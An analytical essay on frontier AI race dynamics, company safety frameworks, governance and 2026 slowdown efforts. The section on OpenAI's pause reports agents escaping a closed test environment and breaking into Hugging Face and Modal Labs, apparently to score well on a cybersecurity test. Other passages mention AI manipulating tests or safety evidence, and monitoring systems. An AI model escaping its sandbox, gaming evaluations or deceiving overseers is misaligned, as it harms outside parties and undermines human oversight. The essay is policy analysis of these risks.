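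Recent work mostly agrees with the earlier model about the effect of the number of rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

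*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of their computing power devoted to capability research, the advance takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three developers had to devote the same share to research, set to maximise their joint value, the advance would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. That joint value excludes everyone outside the companies, so even wholly selfish companies would want to go much more slowly if they could do so together.

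Gan also works out when a racing developer would accept one more month of delay. The delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of danger, added up) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the companies' combined final value that goes to the winner as a prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule it is only r, or 0.25%.

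Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. But Gan chose κ to make the developers race at the assumed speed, so this figure reflects the rivalry needed to explain such a race and is not a measurement of actual rivalry. Removing the competition closes 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the competition and the externality. If the risk at full speed is lower, at 25%, the average falls to 44% and the externality becomes the more important cause.

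### "If we stop, a less careful rival will lead"

Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still conclude that their own company should stay in the race. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He hopes that building carefully and succeeding commercially will make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". The argument depends on several claims, each open to objection.

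The argument for continuing assumes that AI would arrive about as soon if the company stopped. But another developer can speed up the whole field, and fear of AI has already added at least one, OpenAI. In Gan's calculations, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. If one of three developers cuts its research to the level set by a rule meant to bind all three, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Rivals might instead speed up. In the same model, they do so in response to a small act of restraint if the prize for winning is small enough compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins.

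The argument also assumes that the rival would be less careful. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". That is right, but it does not establish which company builds it best, and every developer can assume that its rivals are less careful. Amodei also warns against treating the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. If developers are alike in this respect, it matters less which of them leads.

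Supporters then claim that a careful leader's caution will spread. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, because a team with a long lead can take more precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that these work in the long term. A leader's speed can also spread if rivals hurry to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Once a company is ahead, keeping a careless rival out of first place is a weaker reason for speed, unless that rival is close behind.

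Even if all these claims are true, the company must reduce the danger by leading more than it increases it by taking part. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the careful company leads and q the chance if its rival does. Let w be the amount by which taking part raises the careful company's chance of leading, and a the risk it adds by speeding up the race. Staying in reduces the danger only if

w(q − p) > a

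Suppose p is 15%, q is 20% and w is 40%. Staying in then cuts the risk by two percentage points, so the argument fails if the company's presence adds more than two points by making everyone hurry. These numbers are invented, but a company that relies on the argument should have its own estimates of p, q, w and the risk its presence adds.

Nobody can check the whole argument directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stopped. But outsiders can check parts of it, such as whether rivals copy a leader's safety measures and keep them when they become expensive, and whether rivals release models faster after the leader does. A company could also state in advance what evidence would persuade it to leave the race. Without such a statement, it can use the argument to justify almost any speed, because some rival will nearly always look worse.

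### Losses far in the future

Companies also discount future losses. At a yearly discount rate d, a loss of L in t years counts today as L/(1 + d)ᵗ. The table uses a rate of 10%. Its last column shows how much the chance of catastrophe would have to rise to cancel out an immediate gain of $50 billion for the company worth $900 billion.

| When the loss comes | Value today of a lost dollar | Value today of the $9 billion expected loss | Added risk that cancels the gain |
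|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1.00 | $9.0 billion | 5.6 points |
| In 2 years | 83 cents | $7.4 billion | 6.7 points |
| In 10 years | 39 cents | $3.5 billion | 14 points |
| In 30 years | 6 cents | $0.5 billion | 97 points |

On these figures, a company run only to make money for its owners would accept an almost certain disaster in thirty years in return for $50 billion now. An executive who expects dangerous AI in the 2050s therefore has a financial excuse for ignoring it.

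That excuse is much weaker if very capable AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, as Amodei suggested it might in his January essay. By September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A loss two years away still counts for 83% of its full value, so executives who believe such forecasts can't dismiss the danger as remote. Executives can still doubt the forecasts, or expect any catastrophe to come long after the technology.

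Shorter forecasts don't remove the other reasons to move fast. The owners' expected loss is smaller than their gain even without discounting. Discounting also matters little in Gan's model, where a rate of 3% a year accounts for only 0.25 of the 8.3 percentage points in the threshold for accepting delay.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

A company that slowed down would also delay the benefits of AI, which a complete answer has to weigh against the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, later published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones asks how long society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. The model has no competing companies, only a decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everyone.

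While the AI runs, consumption per person, c, grows at a rate g, and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is its starting level and e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u(c) is the utility (roughly, wellbeing) people get from consumption and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

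Another year of AI costs δ × v(c) and brings a gain of g. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Jones generously assumes that consumption grows by 10% a year (g) while the AI runs, and admits that the values for δ, the annual risk that the AI causes human extinction, are made up. If δ is 1%, the AI should run until v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

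With γ = 1, v rises so slowly that the AI should run for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, after 4.5 years, with a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the AI should run for 2.4 years, with a 2% risk. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should not run the AI at all.

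The same rule explains why a rich executive might refuse the $50 billion gamble. An extra 5.6% for one percentage point of risk is a ratio of 5.6, so even an average American should narrowly turn it down. When γ is 1 or more, the value of life rises with consumption, so richer people should be even more cautious.

In a second version of the model, society takes the risk once, when it adopts the AI. Either growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

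| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because wealth can improve anyone's life only so much. Longer lives matter much more, because they directly offset the risk of death. Anyone who shares Amodei's hopes for medicine could use this result to defend taking a considerable risk.

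Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. For γ = 2 and a singularity, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they become longer. The 91% is hard to take as practical advice. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would consider extinction much worse.

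Society also has options besides adopting or rejecting AI. Jones notes that it might be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), adds the option of a pause. In its corrected calculations, pausing is the best choice in some cases. In the later version of Jones's 2025 paper, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that would be around $300 billion a year, far more than the $9 billion that the risk-taking company in the example stands to lose.

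### What company behaviour could confirm or refute

If rivalry is the main reason for speed, we would expect a developer to test its models for longer when it has a clear lead than when a competitor is close. If it still hurries with a comfortable lead, the better explanation is that other people bear most of the risk, which gives even a company with no rivals a reason to move too fast.

The simple payoff table also implies that no developer will slow down alone. A developer that slowed down for a year or more, and lost customers to faster rivals as a result, would refute that prediction. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in, but a company may be able to stop for security repairs without falling far behind its rivals. The prediction would gain support if companies abandoned promises of restraint as soon as a competitor pulled ahead.

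The break-in also helps test whether greater danger favours restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or widens the race, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Executives have talked much more about pacing since July, as Fudenberg and Koh would expect, but OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing new models. If embedded evaluators report on systems before release, developers' reactions could also test the effect of openness. Fudenberg and Koh would be right if developers relax on learning that no rival has pulled ahead in secret, while Armstrong and colleagues would be right if developers cut corners on learning that a rival is close.

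If executives neglected the danger because it seemed distant, safety's share of their companies' research spending or computing power should have risen as forecasters came to expect powerful AI sooner. The share is a better measure than the total because almost every budget at these companies is growing. Jones's model can't be tested this way, because it concerns how much risk society should accept and doesn't predict what companies will do.

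## What frontier AI companies have changed in how they run themselves

A frontier developer can't force its rivals to slow down, but it can write rules for its own models, give somebody the power to enforce them, and give up money when they conflict with the business. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written such rules. How far the rules restrain them depends on details such as who approves a risk assessment and what a company must do once it crosses one of its thresholds.

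### How a safety framework works

Developers write safety frameworks to settle hard questions before a product launch depends on the answers. A developer lists the model abilities it considers dangerous, sets a capability threshold for each, and decides which safeguards a model will need if it crosses that threshold. The developer then tests new models against the thresholds before deciding whether to release them.

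Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lowest threshold for chemical and biological weapons at models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic must run filters that block requests for such help, vet any users it exempts from the filters, and pay outsiders to look for ways round them. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, from theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model much more capable than those it has already covered.

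The other two companies' frameworks follow similar steps.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
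| What crossing a threshold requires | The safeguards planned for that threshold and a public account of the remaining risk | At "high", safeguards before release; at "critical", safeguards during development too | A review of the case that the risk is acceptable, before release and sometimes before wide internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |

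Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although its Mythos model's skill at finding security flaws alarmed Washington in April 2026.

The companies also treat self-improving AI differently. One way to reach OpenAI's "critical" level is for models to improve by a whole generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI still promises in writing to halt development at that level until it has worked out what safeguards it needs. Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of the pace, which is much easier to reach, but it does not promise to stop there.

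All three companies have kept the option of doing less on safety if competitors do less. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so. Google DeepMind has written that whether it adopts some measures may depend on what the rest of the field does.

The companies also choose most of the tests and judge the results themselves. Anthropic admits in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

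### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

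The promise was never absolute, because Anthropic could amend the policy, and the 2025 version let it consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was crossing the same threshold without comparable ones. That exception depended on what a rival actually did, whereas the new version drops the general promise in anticipation of a situation that Anthropic says "has not yet arisen" but looks likely.

Anthropic's reason is the familiar argument that if a careful developer stops, less careful ones will lead. It adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

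Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model's risks are contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

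Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead may seldom apply. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers also conceal how fast they are progressing, so Anthropic would have trouble getting clear evidence that nobody was close behind. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised to do so.

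If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but carries on partly because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with those rivals, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to get the risk regulated. This covers some of the estimates that the argument for staying in the race needs, but not how much Anthropic's own progress speeds up its competitors, which could reverse the conclusion.

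In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it abandon them openly rather than quietly break its promise later. That is fair, but abandoning them openly also makes the company's remaining promises less believable, because it has shown that it will rewrite a burdensome one before it has to keep it.

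### Anthropic meets its own threshold

The rewritten policy faced its first serious test within nine months, when Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, if automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase, and if the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. It can meet the threshold even if no model can replace its researchers.

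Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress.

The non-profit evaluator METR had already questioned how Anthropic measured its progress towards this point. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw a private version of the report and calculated that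 its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

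METR also carried out a longer investigation from 12 August to 29 October, in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. On METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

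Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. These results are consistent with a doubling but can't establish one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR's tentative guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it. On that guess, if the pace has exactly doubled, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

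Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic has a genuine safety reason for this, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would worsen the race, but it also has an obvious commercial one.

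In October Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Including expectations in the test is sensible because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. But Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

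Meeting the threshold obliged Anthropic to carry out the measures it had planned for this point, but not to stop. These measures include ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" system, which logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by people or models. Anthropic must also report on this work. If it redacts a report heavily, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.

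Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to outperform the outsiders Anthropic pays to do the same work.

Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry at this threshold. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced states could not steal its models for catastrophic use, that its own chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. It should also consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence, since AI might by then be doing much of the safety research. Anthropic's old policy required it to have adequate safeguards before training more capable models, but the new one lets it continue even if it fails to meet the standard it considers necessary for the industry,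 provided that it reports its position honestly.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

Amodei is one of the two people who approve Anthropic's risk reports, so the policy depends heavily on whether anyone can overrule him. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows but doesn't require its directors to put safety ahead of profit. In 2023 the founders therefore gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect some of Anthropic's directors and eventually a majority.

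The trust also has specific powers over safety. It can demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its consent when choosing the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that rivals would create anyway, both the board and the trustees must approve the report. This is a useful check, because that argument is the easiest for companies to abuse. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the protection the trust offers comes mostly from its power to choose directors.

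Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that a special Class F share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take charge only once enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust's membership makes it look more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, founder control has the advantage that outside shareholders can't easily remove Amodei for delaying a profitable model. But it also means nobody has a reliable way to restrain a founder who doesn't want to be careful.

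When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in a new public benefit corporation. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, and its safety and security committee can stop a model's release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

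On paper, this structure comes closer than Anthropic's to making safety outrank profit, and state officials can enforce parts of it. Its main weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members when it began, so the foundation's directors would often be supervising themselves. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, has no comparable structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had long sought more independence and failed to get it.

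### The test of November 2023

OpenAI's old non-profit board had clearer authority than Anthropic's trust, but it lost a confrontation with its chief executive, Sam Altman, within five days. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this. The company's investors had no vote, and its founding documents put the mission ahead of their returns.

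The investors and staff had other ways to apply pressure. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If they had gone, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff, and the same people would have been building AI at Microsoft without a non-profit overseeing them.

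Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, because the staff and the computing power could go elsewhere.

The crisis was an imperfect test of safety against profit. The directors gave the public almost no explanation, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board that could show staff specific evidence of danger might keep the support of more of them. Researchers have since resigned from AI companies over safety, which suggests that some employees would listen.

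Later reforms dealt with only part of this problem. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general gives the foundation better legal support, but neither attorney general can compel engineers to stay. Anthropic's trust would need staff support even more if it tried to restrain the company, because employees and founders can together overrule it. Anthropic's policy gives at least 200 employees access to unredacted risk reports. That access may matter more in such a dispute than any of the trustees' formal rights.

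### OpenAI stops after a break-in

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than its rules, but only if the company would not have taken them anyway for business reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, apparently to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause, covering parts of the company's work on frontier models.

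Neither account gives the length of the pause, so its cost is hard to estimate. Training delays are expensive because specialised chips lose value while idle, but OpenAI may have moved the chips to other work. The company still released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. Within days it also revealed that it had a stronger, unreleased model.

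OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop. A company that doesn't know how its agents escaped risks a second incident, along with lawsuits and the loss of customers who run the same agents on their own systems. The pause shows that OpenAI could stop when it had an urgent reason, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would stop for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

OpenAI allowed some outside scrutiny, and METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. In September the company was still working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the lack of such a policy was "the big issue" and that OpenAI was not the only company without one.

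The break-in may yet cost more than the pause did. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to prevent such accidents. The case could also make companies more reluctant to disclose them, because the lawsuit uses what OpenAI disclosed about the break-in.

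### A share sale put off

In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year. He told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this disappointed investors who had hoped for a very large share sale.

The decision is plausibly connected to safety, because a private company can delay a product without having to explain a disappointing quarter to public shareholders. OpenAI gives up a large source of money for now, and its employees and early investors wait longer to sell their shares freely. But it had raised enormous sums privately before and could do so again, so it loses only whatever better terms a public sale in 2026 would have offered over a private or later one. The difference could be small, or even in OpenAI's favour.

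Altman also had reasons to wait that were unrelated to extinction risk. In an S-1, OpenAI would have had to detail its heavy losses and describe the Hugging Face break-in only months after it happened, and investors could have sued over any mistake. Anthropic was about to sell its own shares, and two very large sales close together would have competed for the same buyers.

OpenAI has so far kept to its decision not to go public in 2026, and had published no S-1 by early December. This confirms the delay but doesn't show the reason for it. Better evidence would be a list of the safety work that Altman thought going public would obstruct, and how much of it OpenAI finished before selling any shares. Going public in 2027 would not show that he was insincere, because he ruled out a sale only for 2026.

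### Anthropic's delays

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

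He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, the company now does in six weeks what used to take about twelve. That comparison probably exaggerates the loss, since the delay affected only one model and the company's other research could continue. The delay is still a stronger act than OpenAI's pause, because nothing had yet gone wrong.

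But protecting the weights also has commercial value, because a thief who copied them would have a product Anthropic had spent a fortune developing. Better alignment also makes a model more reliable for paying customers. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway.

Amodei disclosed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. If the company had decided on it before trading began, buyers might reasonably have wanted to know. Anthropic can't easily argue both that the delay was a serious competitive sacrifice and that it was too minor to interest investors.

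Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total eight weeks, but they would slow research by much less than that because researchers could keep using the previous model. The main value of the wait may be to give staff time to find faults in a model before it helps build its successor.

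Amodei has also pointed to earlier sacrifices. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei said in November that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Holding back a model reduces sales, but it can also save scarce computing power, and the company can keep using the model internally. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers reduces revenue but keeps the product away from possible competitors.

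Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but adds that sometimes it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions in ways that are hard to see. That seems about right. The six-week delay is the best example of restraint that Anthropic's policy did not require, and it came shortly after the company met a threshold at which the old policy would have required more. But the delay is far too short to refute the prediction that no developer will slow down alone for long.

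### Evaluators with desks and badges

Outsiders could judge such delays much better if someone independent had seen the original plans. In September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will each get a desk, a badge and a work laptop, and will be free to publish their findings. Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same.

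The direct cost is small for companies of this size. The larger risk is that an evaluator could leak a valuable method or publish an embarrassing finding. But outside scrutiny can also reassure customers and help a company argue that it doesn't need stricter regulation. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their promises would look like a bid for regulatory capture.

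Responsible practices also help with hiring. Amodei writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If he is right, commercial self-interest can spread safety measures. OpenAI's quick promise to use evaluators too is slight evidence for this. The evidence will be much stronger if OpenAI gives its evaluators the same access and keeps them after they criticise the company.

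Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised. METR's 11-week assessment, which began a month before that promise, gives some idea of what such evaluators might achieve. The researchers learned enough to challenge the company's August report, but Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from what they published, though METR was at least able to disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. If embedded evaluators work on the same terms, the public will see their conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

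OpenAI has more left to do. When Altman made his promise, he said only that he would share more soon. New York assemblyman Alex Bores has accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that welcomes evaluators but opposes compulsory audits is not necessarily hypocritical, since it might object to a badly drafted law, but it can dismiss a voluntary evaluator whenever it wants.

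## Attempts to slow down together and to change the rules

A company that slows down alone may lose business to faster rivals, so in the second half of 2026 people at several leading developers tried to get all developers to slow down together. Their effort had more support from chief executives than any earlier one, but the White House opposed it. By early December they had won some outside scrutiny, a few short delays and a set of voluntary promises, but no agreement on how fast companies may develop AI.

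### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier*, by the online user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, put the total at 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison later put it at 1,324. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind also signed.

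The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. They worried that AI systems might begin to design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, but did not want a pause now.

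This request was weaker than the one in the 2023 open letter, which named a threshold and a six-month period. But no head of a leading laboratory signed the 2023 letter, while people who run the research signed this statement, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The companies gave up little by signing, since the statement asked for help from the government and required nothing of employers. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories still withheld their names, perhaps because they expected trouble at work.

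Some people soon went further. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees and also called for mandatory rules. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios.

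### Two resignations and an essay

Jacob Coxon helped turn this industry discussion into a political issue when he resigned from Anthropic in September, less than two months before the midterm elections, and warned that AI could kill everyone. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*), so politicians could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could do something about AI.

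David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Coxon's warning was a forecast, and even people who work at AI companies can't be certain about the future. Robinson, however, was criticising how OpenAI worked, which he was well placed to judge, and other reporting supports him. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

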